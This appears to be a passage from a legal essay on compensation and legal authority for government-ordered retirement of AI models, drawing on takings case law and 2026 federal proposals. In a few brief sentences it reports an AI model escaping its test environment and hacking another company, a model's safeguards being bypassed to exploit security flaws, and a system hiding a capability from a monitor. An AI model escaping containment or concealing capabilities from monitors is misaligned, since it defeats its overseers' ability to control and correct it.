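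The law also reverses the presumption that helped Los Angeles against Gage. If an owner disputes the figures, the city must prove they are right, and in court it must do so by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. This change may matter as much as the payment rule, because many owners have lost amortisation cases for lack of evidence. The owner can generally keep operating during the appeal, but an official can ask for an order to stop the use sooner by certifying facts that point to imminent peril to life or property.

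### The Los Angeles oil phase-out

Los Angeles has been trying to limit oil drilling since its first zoning ordinance in 1925, which barred new wells in some areas but let existing ones continue. *Beverly Oil Co. v. City of Los Angeles* (Shenk, 1953) involved a company with seven wells surrounded by heavy traffic and shops, with dense housing a little further out. The company challenged a ban on drilling new wells or deepening old ones. The California Supreme Court upheld the ban six to one, partly because the company could keep producing and had permission to drill several replacement wells on one part of its land. During the lawsuit the city added a rule that nonconforming wells must close after 20 years, but the court did not decide whether that rule was lawful.

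In December 2022 the city council voted 12–0 to make every oil well in the city a nonconforming use, which brought them all under a 20-year limit already in the zoning code. The ordinance banned new wells and barred operators from redrilling, deepening or maintaining existing ones, except to deal with a threat to health, safety or the environment. The operators said that wells fail without this work, so the ban on maintenance could have shut some long before the 20 years were up. A retirement schedule for AI could raise the same problem if it let a model stay in service for a fixed period but barred the provider from updating it.

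Oil companies and royalty owners brought six lawsuits over the ordinance. The operators of one drilling site argued, among other things, that the city had taken their property without compensation, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Warren E&P, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles*. The trial court first considered whether the ordinance conflicted with state law, and Judge Kin (2024), in *Warren E&P, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles*, concluded that it did. A California statute required a state official to decide which production methods were suitable for each well, and the ordinance gave part of that decision to the city's zoning administrator. The final ruling, on 6 September 2024, blocked the ordinance on this ground alone, so the court never decided whether a 20-year phase-out is a taking.

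Kin relied on a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court struck down similar limits in Monterey County. Legal Planet's *New bill takes up local oil drilling phase outs* (2024) pointed out that the decision expressly left open whether a city could ban oil production through ordinary zoning. The legislature settled that question with AB 3233, which Governor Newsom signed on 25 September 2024, less than three weeks after the trial court's ruling. Under the California Legislature's *Public Resources Code section 3106.1*, a city or county may now prohibit all oil and gas operations or particular methods, and the owner has to plug the wells. The section does not mention compensation, so it leaves the takings claim unresolved.

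The city then repealed the 2022 ordinance so that it could pass a new one, and in the meantime oil companies could operate much as before, LAist's *LA city repeals oil phaseout law* reported. The council passed the new ordinance 13–0 on 28 October 2026, according to Tidmarsh's *LA City Council votes to ban oil drilling citywide* (2026), and Mayor Karen Bass signed it the next day. Existing wells must stop within 20 years of the date it takes effect, unless an earlier deadline applies, according to Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Signs Ordinance Banning New Oil and Gas Drilling* (2026). The old ordinance would have closed them by January 2043, so the legal defeat gave the operators almost four more years, until late 2046 or soon after.

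Los Angeles City Planning's *Oil and Gas Drilling Ordinance* (2025), a fact sheet on the draft, says the 20 years give operators time to recoup their capital investments. The city has also commissioned studies of whether some operators could do so sooner, though it would have to amend the code again to shorten the period. If the studies find that an operator recovered its money years ago, the city could make the argument that succeeded against the 31 older billboards in Monterey, and the operator could reply with Justice Sullivan's objection to it.

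The takings question remains open. Goodlede's news digest *Los Angeles becomes the largest US city to ban oil drilling* reported that the oil industry has challenged the ordinance as an unlawful taking. It is unclear whether this refers to a new lawsuit or to the claims companies made against the 2022 version.

### Whether waiting turns a taking into regulation

The courts in *Hoffmann* and *PA Northwestern* took the same view as Justice Lake's dissent in *Joyner*, that a delayed taking is still a taking.

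The usual reply is that all regulation lowers the value of somebody's property. Hunter, dissenting in *Ailes v. Decatur County Area Planning Commission*, wrote that some private loss is unavoidable when a government regulates for the general welfare, and that courts almost everywhere weigh the loss against the public gain. If every loss required payment, governments could regulate very little.

The court in *Odegard* explained why existing uses might be different. When a city zones vacant land, the owner loses some possible uses but benefits from similar limits on the neighbours. The court thought that this exchange does not work for an owner who has to close an existing business. That seems mostly right. Gage's lots may have become more pleasant to live on once the whole street was residential, but such a gain will rarely make up for the loss of a profitable business that cannot move.

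The objection is also right that a grace period is not payment, because the profit an owner makes during it already belonged to the owner, as the Texas example shows. But the objection depends on the assumption that closing the business immediately would have been a taking. Courts disagree about that because they disagree about what they are protecting. The majority in *PA Northwestern* thought it was the right to continue the use, which a deadline destroys whether it comes after 90 days or 20 years. The courts in *Gage* and *National Advertising* saw it as closer to the money the owner had put in, so a long enough period can leave little to compensate.

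I am inclined to say the investment view suits some assets much better than others.

The owner of a billboard with five years of life left loses little from a five-year deadline, but a shop owner forced off a busy corner loses a location that would not have worn out. AI models are probably more like billboards, because providers replace them often and customers move to newer ones. The objection to amortisation without payment would have little practical force if few people still wanted the model at the deadline, but much more if it was still earning well.

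An absolute rule has drawbacks. Nix warned that it would lock a community into old ideas of what is offensive. The majority quoted an earlier statement that a zoning law amounts to a taking if it deprives an owner of the lawful use of property. If applied literally outside zoning, that statement would require payment for many ordinary bans on products that were legal when people bought them.

### What an AI schedule would meet in three states

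A provider facing a Pennsylvania law that retired its models would rely on *PA Northwestern*. The case concerns a township's zoning of land, but some of its reasoning is broader. The state constitution protects "property" in general, and the majority quoted an earlier case saying that no government body, including the legislature, may "substantially destroy" the lawful use of property without compensation. The state would answer that the right to continue a nonconforming use is attached to a particular piece of land, and that no zoning case gives a company a vested right to keep selling a software service. The state probably has the better argument, because the broader reading would threaten many product bans. It could also invoke the nuisance exception if it had good evidence that the old models were dangerous.

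The Texas law covers only orders by cities under their zoning rules, so it would not apply to a statewide schedule for retiring AI models. It would matter if a city rezoned land to force out an existing data centre. A provider challenging a state law would have to rely on the state and federal constitutions, and the *Mbogo* ruling on vested rights would be an obstacle. Texas legislators might well still want to compensate AI companies, since the law passed the Senate 30–1 and the House 136–8.

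California has no general rule against amortisation, and its courts would probably ask whether the period was reasonable. A provider that had spent heavily on a model shortly before the law passed could cite *La Mesa* and *National Advertising* to ask for more time. Those cases concern buildings and signs, however, and AB 3233 covers only oil and gas. The new Los Angeles ordinance may eventually produce a closer precedent because it leaves oil companies nowhere in the city to drill, whereas Gage could move to another street. A provider under a statewide retirement order would similarly have nowhere in California to offer its model, though it could still do so in other states.

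## Deciding whether the danger calls for an immediate ban or a grace period

Even the states that protect existing businesses most strongly make exceptions for danger, as Pennsylvania does for nuisances and Texas for imminent peril. The judges in *Modjeska* likewise treated dangerous billboards differently from ugly ones. In general, the more serious the harm a government can prove, the less time and money it has had to give the owner.

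The usual authority for giving the owner neither is a group of Supreme Court decisions from 1887 to 1928, which later cases have narrowed.

### A brewery, a brickyard and some cedar trees

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. In November 1880 Kansas voters banned the making and selling of alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The act enforcing the ban became law on 19 February 1881 and took effect ten weeks later, on 1 May. Mugler kept operating, and a court fined him $100 for brewing and $100 for a single sale. Both sides agreed that the brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose, so the ban would cost him at least three-quarters of its value.

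In a similar Kansas case, a federal judge ruled that a state could not prohibit a lawful business without paying compensation, according to Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, a teaching summary. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). The majority held that a ban on using property in ways that valid legislation declares harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking, because the owner keeps the property and can use it for anything lawful. Kansas had never promised Mugler that the law would stay the same. But the judges also said that courts should strike down a supposed safety law that has "no real or substantial relation" to safety.

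J. C. Hadacheck bought about eight acres of clay land outside Los Angeles in 1902 and made bricks on it. The city later annexed the area, which became mainly residential, and banned brickmaking across about three square miles. Hadacheck said the land was worth $800,000 for brickmaking and no more than $60,000 for anything else, and the city did not specifically deny those figures. They imply a loss of 92.5 per cent, though later courts have usually put it at 87.5 per cent.

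In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a brickyard owner's conviction for breaking a city ordinance against making bricks on his site. The city had produced affidavits that smoke, soot and fumes from the yard had made people nearby ill. The Court would not consider whether a milder rule might have worked, and reasoned that letting established businesses block the police power would "fix a city forever in its primitive conditions". But the ordinance still let Hadacheck dig up the clay and take it elsewhere, although he said the cost would be prohibitive, and the Court left open whether the city could have banned the digging too. A retirement order that let a provider use its model's weights in other ways would resemble the brickmaking ban, while an order forbidding all use of them would be closer to a ban that also covered digging, on which the Court did not rule.

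The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) concerned a Virginia law meant to protect apple orchards from cedar rust, a fungus that ruins apples but does not affect the value of the red cedars that carry it. The fungus spreads only from one species to the other and can travel at least two miles. Felling the cedars was the only practical way to control it. The state entomologist ordered the owners of many ornamental cedars to cut them down. A Virginia court awarded the owners $100 for the work and let them keep the timber, but gave them nothing for the trees or their land's lost value.

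The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this because Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apple orchards, and doing nothing would in effect have been a choice to lose the apples. The state could prefer the orchards, which supported much of the rural economy, without deciding whether the cedars were a nuisance under judge-made common law. The owners also had some protection against a careless order, since the entomologist had to investigate, put the findings in writing and defend them in court if an owner appealed.

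### What survives of the older rulings

Courts still cite these decisions, and a California appeal court cited both *Hadacheck* and *Miller* in 2017. But all of them applied the Due Process Clause, and *Mugler* and *Hadacheck* were decided before the Supreme Court recognised regulatory takings in 1922. It is no longer safe to rely on them for the rule that a government never has to pay when it stops a harmful use.

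The main limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). Lucas bought two beachfront lots in 1986 for $975,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1992), intending to build houses. Two years later, a state law barred any permanent dwelling there. The Court adopted the total-loss rule by six votes to three, with a "nuisance exception" for uses that the state's existing property and nuisance law already prohibited.

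A legislature cannot trigger the exception just by describing a use as harmful. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion, Justice Scalia pointed out that lawyers can write such a description for almost any law, so a test based on it would only show "whether the legislature has a stupid staff". Justice Blackmun objected in dissent that the older cases had not depended on the common law, noting that Mugler's brewery was not a common-law nuisance.

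The two positions can be reconciled because Mugler and Hadacheck both kept property of some value, so the total-loss rule would not have helped either of them. A court today would probably weigh their claims under the *Penn Central* test, where the harm their businesses caused would count heavily in the government's favour but would not decide the case by itself.

*Lucas* gave two examples of the exception. A state need not compensate a lakebed owner for stopping landfill that would flood the neighbours, or a company for having to remove a nuclear power station found to sit on an earthquake fault. The power station is the closer parallel to an AI model, because it was lawful when it opened and the danger was discovered later. But nuisance is mainly a matter of state law, and *Lucas* was about land. A provider would certainly dispute that answering requests over the internet can be a nuisance,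 and judges in different states might disagree on the question.

### When courts refuse payment outright

Nuisance is one of many grounds on which courts deny compensation without weighing the owner's loss. *Per Se Non-Takings* (Davidson and Mulvaney, 2025) collects them. Under the doctrine of necessity, officials have destroyed property without paying for it, including buildings destroyed to stop a fire from spreading and property destroyed to prevent floods. Some courts applied similar reasoning to business closures early in the coronavirus pandemic. Law enforcement is another ground. In *Lech v. Jackson*, police in Colorado damaged a house so badly while pursuing an armed suspect that the owners had to demolish it, and a federal appeals court still denied their takings claim.

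National security is a third ground, and a legislature might be tempted to invoke it for AI. Davidson and Mulvaney's examples mostly involve sanctions and foreign assets, including the case of New York landlords who lost tenants because of sanctions against Yugoslavia. These examples would better support an order against a model controlled by a hostile state than an order against an ageing American model.

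Davidson and Mulvaney also warn that these categories are less rigid than they sound, since a judge has to decide whether the facts fit. Necessity would fit an order to shut down a model during an attack that depended on it. It would not fit well with a retirement date two years away, because a government that can wait two years will struggle to show that it had no time for alternatives.

### Healthy turkeys and contaminated eggs

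The Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals in takings claims against the national government, has decided two poultry cases in which the danger was real. The link between the danger and the particular owner's property was weak in one case and strong in the other.

Andrew and Elizabeth Yancey bought about 3,300 breeding turkeys in Virginia in November 1983 to sell hatching eggs to customers in other states. Bird flu had broken out in Pennsylvania that autumn, and milder cases appeared in Virginia. The US Department of Agriculture imposed a quarantine that stopped the Yanceys from shipping birds or eggs out of the state. They learned of it from a newspaper the day before it began. Their flock tested healthy, but feeding it cost up to $1,800 a week and they could find no local buyer for the eggs or the breeding stock. They sold the birds, earlier valued at $91,616, as meat for $20,887.

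The Federal Circuit's *Yancey v. United States* (1990) held that the government had to compensate the Yanceys for the loss a quarantine caused them. The loss was 77 per cent, smaller than in *Hadacheck*, but the judges refused to treat the percentages in earlier cases as a threshold. They gave weight to the lack of warning and asked why the Yanceys should bear the loss "when their turkeys were not diseased". The quarantine was a proper use of government power, but that did not decide who should pay for it. The judges also cited a Florida ruling that the state had to pay for healthy citrus trees it destroyed to control a disease.

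Another federal appeals court had reached the opposite result, denying payment to a chicken company affected by the same outbreak. The Federal Circuit distinguished that case because the company could still sell its chickens for their intended purpose inside the quarantine area, but added that it disagreed with the decision to the extent that the two cases were alike.

Rose Acre Farms was in a worse position than the Yanceys because investigators had traced illness to its products. About 450 people fell ill in three salmonella outbreaks linked to its eggs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Rose Acre Farms*. The Department of Agriculture left the farms open but barred them from selling eggs in their shells across state lines until they had met its conditions, usually by emptying and disinfecting the henhouses. They could still sell the eggs for pasteurisation.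 The restrictions affected one or more of the farms for 25 months. A trial court awarded the company about $5.4 million for the lost income, but the Federal Circuit reversed the award in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009), finding no taking under the *Penn Central* test.

### Matching the order to the reason

A government might retire a model because it has done serious harm, has a defect nobody can fix, has safeguards below a current standard, or is simply old. No court has ruled on any of these grounds for retiring an AI model. For each, the table lists the evidence and the type of order that the cases above seem to support.

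| Reason for retirement | Evidence a regulator would need | Order that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated serious harm | Incidents traced to the model, or repeatable tests showing that it adds substantially to a serious danger; reasons why milder limits would fail | Immediate withdrawal without payment, with a prompt hearing |
| A known defect that nobody can fix | Proof that the fault lies in the model itself; failed attempts at repair; an estimate of how often it causes harm and how badly | Immediate limits on risky uses, then withdrawal within weeks or months; at most, payment of removal costs |
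| Safeguards below a current standard | A published test connected to a real harm, and the model's result on it | A deadline to upgrade or withdraw, without payment |
| Age alone | Evidence that risk rises with age across the whole class, and a reason not to test models individually | A long grace period with exemptions for models that pass a test, or payment |

Tracing harm to a model will often be harder than tracing salmonella to a farm. The fault may lie in a deployer's product, or several models may have been capable of the same dangerous answer. If an attacker could get equal help from a newer model, removing the old one prevents little. The regulator may have to issue an emergency order before these questions are settled, so the provider should get a hearing within days. If the regulator turns out to have been wrong about the model, the provider could cite *Yancey* in a respectable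 claim for compensation.

For a defect, the regulator has to show that only retirement will work, as Virginia could with its cedars. Many faults in AI products come from the surrounding software, which a provider can change without withdrawing the model itself. Refusing all payment also gives a provider a reason not to look for defects if it expects to lose a valuable model by reporting one. The statute behind the poultry quarantines let the government pay for infected birds, and the Federal Circuit read its history as showing that Congress wanted farmers to cooperate. Covering some of a provider's costs when it reports a defect itself, or allowing it more time, might be worthwhile.

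*Patterson v. Kentucky*, which the Supreme Court later described in *Mugler*, is the best precedent for enforcing a new safety standard against an old product. Patterson sold an oil patented in 1867. In 1874 Kentucky penalised the sale of oils that would ignite below 130° Fahrenheit, as Patterson's did. The Supreme Court upheld the law, so neither the patent nor the years of lawful sale gave Patterson a right to go on selling the oil.

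A retirement law built this way would let the provider choose between improving the safeguards and withdrawing the model. Many providers could comply by adding filters or monitoring around an old model, in which case the law would retire fewer models but might remove most of the danger. The legislature would need a safety reason for where it set the standard, though. Without one, a test that only the newest models could pass would in effect be an age limit, and the Supreme Court said in *Mugler* that courts are not to be "misled by mere pretences".

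Age alone is the weakest ground for retiring a model without compensation. A provider whose old model has passed every safety test is in much the same position as the Yanceys, since the government would be removing a sound product because it belongs to a suspect group. The rule might be valid if the legislature had good evidence that older models are riskier on average, but *Yancey* shows that a valid rule can still require payment. A grace period would help the government by removing one of the Yanceys' best arguments, that they had only one day's warning. An exemption for models that pass a test would help more, because the law would then not apply to the soundest models.

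### Why wait if the model is dangerous?

The strongest objection to combining a safety rationale with a long grace period is that each undermines the other. If the model is dangerous, the public should not have to live with it for another three years, but if three more years of use are safe, it is hard to see why the provider should have to withdraw it at all.

A risk can be tolerable for a short time but not indefinitely. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of contributing to an accident that costs $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a year. Banning it immediately would cost customers $30 million because they would have no time to test a replacement. With a year's notice, the disruption would cost them $5 million. The expected cost of waiting a year is therefore $15 million, half the cost of an immediate ban, but leaving the model in service permanently would add an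 expected $10 million every year.

Interim limits strengthen the case for waiting. A regulator could bar new customers, keep the model out of the riskiest uses, or require closer monitoring. If such limits cut the chance of an accident by 70 per cent at little cost, the total falls to $8 million. Under the egg rules, pasteurisation similarly let farms keep selling eggs while protecting the people who ate them. Interim limits would be much less effective for an open-weight model.

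By the same arithmetic, if the annual chance of an accident were 5 per cent, a year's delay would cost $55 million and the regulator should withdraw the model immediately. The two options break even at 2.5 per cent. Real estimates will rarely be that precise, and an average doesn't show who bears the risk. The provider earns money during the grace period, while other people may suffer the accident. Where the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability with any confidence, the reply mostly fails.

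The objection also has some force in court. Kansas gave its brewers ten weeks and still won, so a short delay need not defeat the government's case. But a provider would cite a three-year schedule as proof that the legislature saw no emergency or nuisance, and a judge might well agree. The government would then have to rely on the fairness of the period and the ordinary takings test. That may be acceptable for a law aimed at moderate risks, as long as the regulator can act sooner if new evidence shows greater danger, as Los Angeles County could in *Livingston Rock*.

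## Finding the legal authority to order retirement

An official needs legal authority to retire a model, however good the safety case. Courts in the zoning cases could mostly assume that authority, because the state had given it to the city and the garage or billboard stood within the city limits. A hosted model may run on servers far from its users, so a government other than the city will usually have to act.

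### What cities and states can reach

Zoning governs land use. A city could rezone the site of a data centre and give it five years to close, and the amortisation cases would then apply fairly directly. But the provider could run the same model from another state, perhaps without its customers in the city noticing. An ordinance barring local firms from using a certain model would regulate business conduct, which zoning law does not authorise. Some cities have wider powers under their state constitutions, but a retirement date that applied in only one city would be easy to evade. A city can more safely stop using the model in its own offices.

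A state legislature has the police power, so it needs no special grant of authority. It could forbid providers to offer certain models to customers within the state, much as states ban the sale of some products made elsewhere. Providers would then have to work out where their customers are. They could use billing addresses and internet addresses, though internet addresses give only a rough location and users can disguise them. A state order would remove the model from that state's market, but the same servers could keep running it for customers elsewhere.

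No state seems to have tried to require retirement by law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI. California may go further, since recommendations it published on 18 November call for baseline safety standards and would allow emergency shutdowns, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers. An emergency power would still not let officials set a date for withdrawing a model that was causing no trouble.

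### What federal agencies can do now

Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. Some can already force particular AI products off the market. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of cars with a safety defect, and the Food and Drug Administration can do the same for medical devices that threaten patients' health. These powers may cover a model embedded in a car or a scanner, but only if the agency finds such a defect or health risk in the product.

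No agency has general power over AI models. The executive order President Trump signed around the start of June 2026 made federal reviews of new models voluntary, as the title of Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) indicates.

Even so, two models went offline that same month because of an older statute. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls barred access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June.

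The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but it offers little legal support for a retirement schedule. The order concerned foreigners' access, and a provider able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans. A state order might similarly lead a provider to withdraw a model everywhere if that were easier than identifying customers in one state.

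### Why Congress would rely on the Commerce Clause

Congress has no police power, but the Constitution lets it regulate commerce "among the several States". In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court read this power to cover the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. A company in California that sells model access to a hospital in Ohio engages in interstate commerce.

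A copy of an open-weight model on someone's own computer is a harder case, but *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) probably covers it. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. Congress could make a similar argument about private copies of a model, although they would still be hard to find.

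The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was evidently written with the Commerce Clause in mind. It defines a frontier developer as a company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and uses nearly the same phrase to define deploying a model. A retirement statute could borrow this wording. The Commerce Clause would give Congress the power to order retirement, but the Takings Clause would still apply.

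### The powers proposed in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 would let officials block or shut down models. None had become law by late November.

The earliest was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. That part drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is unclear whether the draft would have let an agency withdraw a deployed model.

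Obernolte and Trahan then backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers only the most advanced models and does include such a power. Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act appeared the same day. The week before, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. By late August, one House member wanted to add model-containment rules to the FRONTIER Act and was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

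In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, but they had not published its text when Stan described it in mid-September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was doubtful that a bill would appear before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

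Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that the company would rewrite a passage that overrides state laws. The most recent plan is an outline of a SAFE AI Act from three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They were still seeking comments on the bill's text when they announced the outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

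| Proposal | Does it reach deployed models? | What must officials show? | Who decides? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Yes | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA | No provision |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yes | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | No provision in the section on emergency orders |
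| Senate draft (September) | Unclear; reports describe blocking releases | The model is unsafe, by a test not yet published | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Unknown |
| Anthropic's bill (October) | Unclear | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Unknown |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Probably, since it would "stop dangerous models" | A serious and immediate danger | Not stated in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |

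If a bill does not mention compensation, a provider can generally still claim it. The Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for payment after a taking, and courts assume this remedy is available unless Congress has withdrawn it.

### Could an emergency power retire a model?

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure, but it would be a bad fit for retirement. The Secretary must find a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's bill uses similar figures, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026). An ageing model that helped with thousands of small frauds would probably not qualify, however large the total loss.

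The orders are also temporary. The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Keeping a model out of service permanently would therefore require a new finding about four times a year, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

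A developer can challenge the law's constitutionality in court at any time, but it cannot challenge the facts behind a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so it could lose up to 45 days of sales first.

Someone drafting a retirement law could still borrow parts of the FRONTIER Act. An order under the Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, which would probably include a cloud company selling the model under contract. The order also covers modified copies of the model and, unless it says otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. A retirement law should probably leave out the rule on later models, because it could ban the replacement along with the old model.

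Both July bills would miss some of the oldest models. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI used about a fifth of that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The U.S. House kill switch bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud computing prices. If officials used current prices, a model that cost $150 million to train would no longer be covered once prices halved. The Secretary could correct this in the annual update of the definitions.

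The kill switch bill comes closer to permanent withdrawal in that it sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. It also covers incidents that have harmed nobody, such as a system hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism. But the action must be proportionate to the incident, and the company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

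*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, criticises the FRONTIER Act because three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no actual harm, yet the government can act only on "large events". A scheduled retirement law could fill part of that gap, but Congress would have to write it separately. Federal officials can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency procedure, so a retirement schedule would need a different justification, such as a safety standard that older models fail.

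### Why deletion orders are a weak precedent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has already made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them.

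A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that the government said the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images and algorithms from a facial recognition system that the FTC said had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

The government paid no compensation under these orders, which go further than retirement because the company loses the model itself. But the orders were meant to stop a company from keeping what it had gained by breaking the law, and a provider facing scheduled retirement has not broken the law.

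All three companies also settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. To treat the sale of an old model as unfair, the FTC would have to show that the sale causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It might be able to show this if a provider hid a dangerous flaw from customers, but the model's age alone would not be enough.

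### The EU's deadlines for models already on the market

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a retirement schedule because it sets deadlines for existing products. Providers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the act's duties, which include technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Newer models had to comply from the start.

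The act is more lenient toward existing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most are exempt from the new duties unless someone significantly changes their design after the cut-off date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The cut-off for existing systems appears to move with these dates, which would exempt more systems.

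None of these dates requires a provider to withdraw a compliant model, even one that is ten years old. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider need not retrain an older model where this is impossible, as long as it discloses and justifies the gap. The Commission can separately require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but only if there is a breach or a serious risk.

The EU has in effect chosen the third of the four grounds for retirement discussed earlier, a current standard with a deadline to upgrade or withdraw. An American legislature could copy the method, though the EU's choice is little guide to what the US Constitution would allow. The exemption for unchanged systems can also work against safety, because it gives providers a reason to leave an old system alone when they might have improved it.

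### Challenges other than a takings claim

A provider would probably bring several other claims alongside its takings claim, and a court could decide the case on one of those instead. A court struck down the first Los Angeles oil ordinance because it conflicted with state law, before reaching the question of compensation.

The strongest objection to an agency's retirement order is that the agency lacks statutory authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use an old section of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court required clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. An agency that tried to retire a whole generation of models under export or consumer-protection law would face the same requirement and probably lose. This objection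 would mostly disappear if Congress wrote retirement dates into a statute or clearly told an agency to set them.

Only state retirement schedules are at risk of federal preemption, and the size of that risk depends on what Congress does next. Under *Arizona v. United States* (2012), a state law gives way when Congress has expressly overridden it, when federal rules leave no room for it, or when it conflicts with federal law. Because there is no federal statute on advanced models, a provider currently has little basis for a preemption claim.

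The FRONTIER Act would change that, though perhaps only in part. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A law that only set a withdrawal date would fall outside all three areas. A schedule that exempted any model passing an independent safety test might fall under third-party auditing, because it would make outside evaluation a condition of staying in service. So an exemption that made a state schedule fairer and easier to defend against a takings claim could also make it easier to preempt. A state might reduce this risk by testing the models itself, although the bill's definition of verification covers checks by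 anyone other than the developer. The SAFE AI Act outline would avoid the problem, since its sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

A free speech claim would be serious but would probably not defeat a retirement law. The closest authority is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied. But it treated the law as neutral about content because the government was concerned about the data TikTok collected on its users, so it asked only whether the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A court would probably apply the same test to a retirement schedule based on a model's age or on a security standard. The government would need evidence that older models are more dangerous,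 and a provider could argue that filters or monitoring would address the danger with less effect on speech. If legislators chose models for retirement because of the political opinions the models expressed, a court would apply a much stricter test and almost certainly strike down the law.

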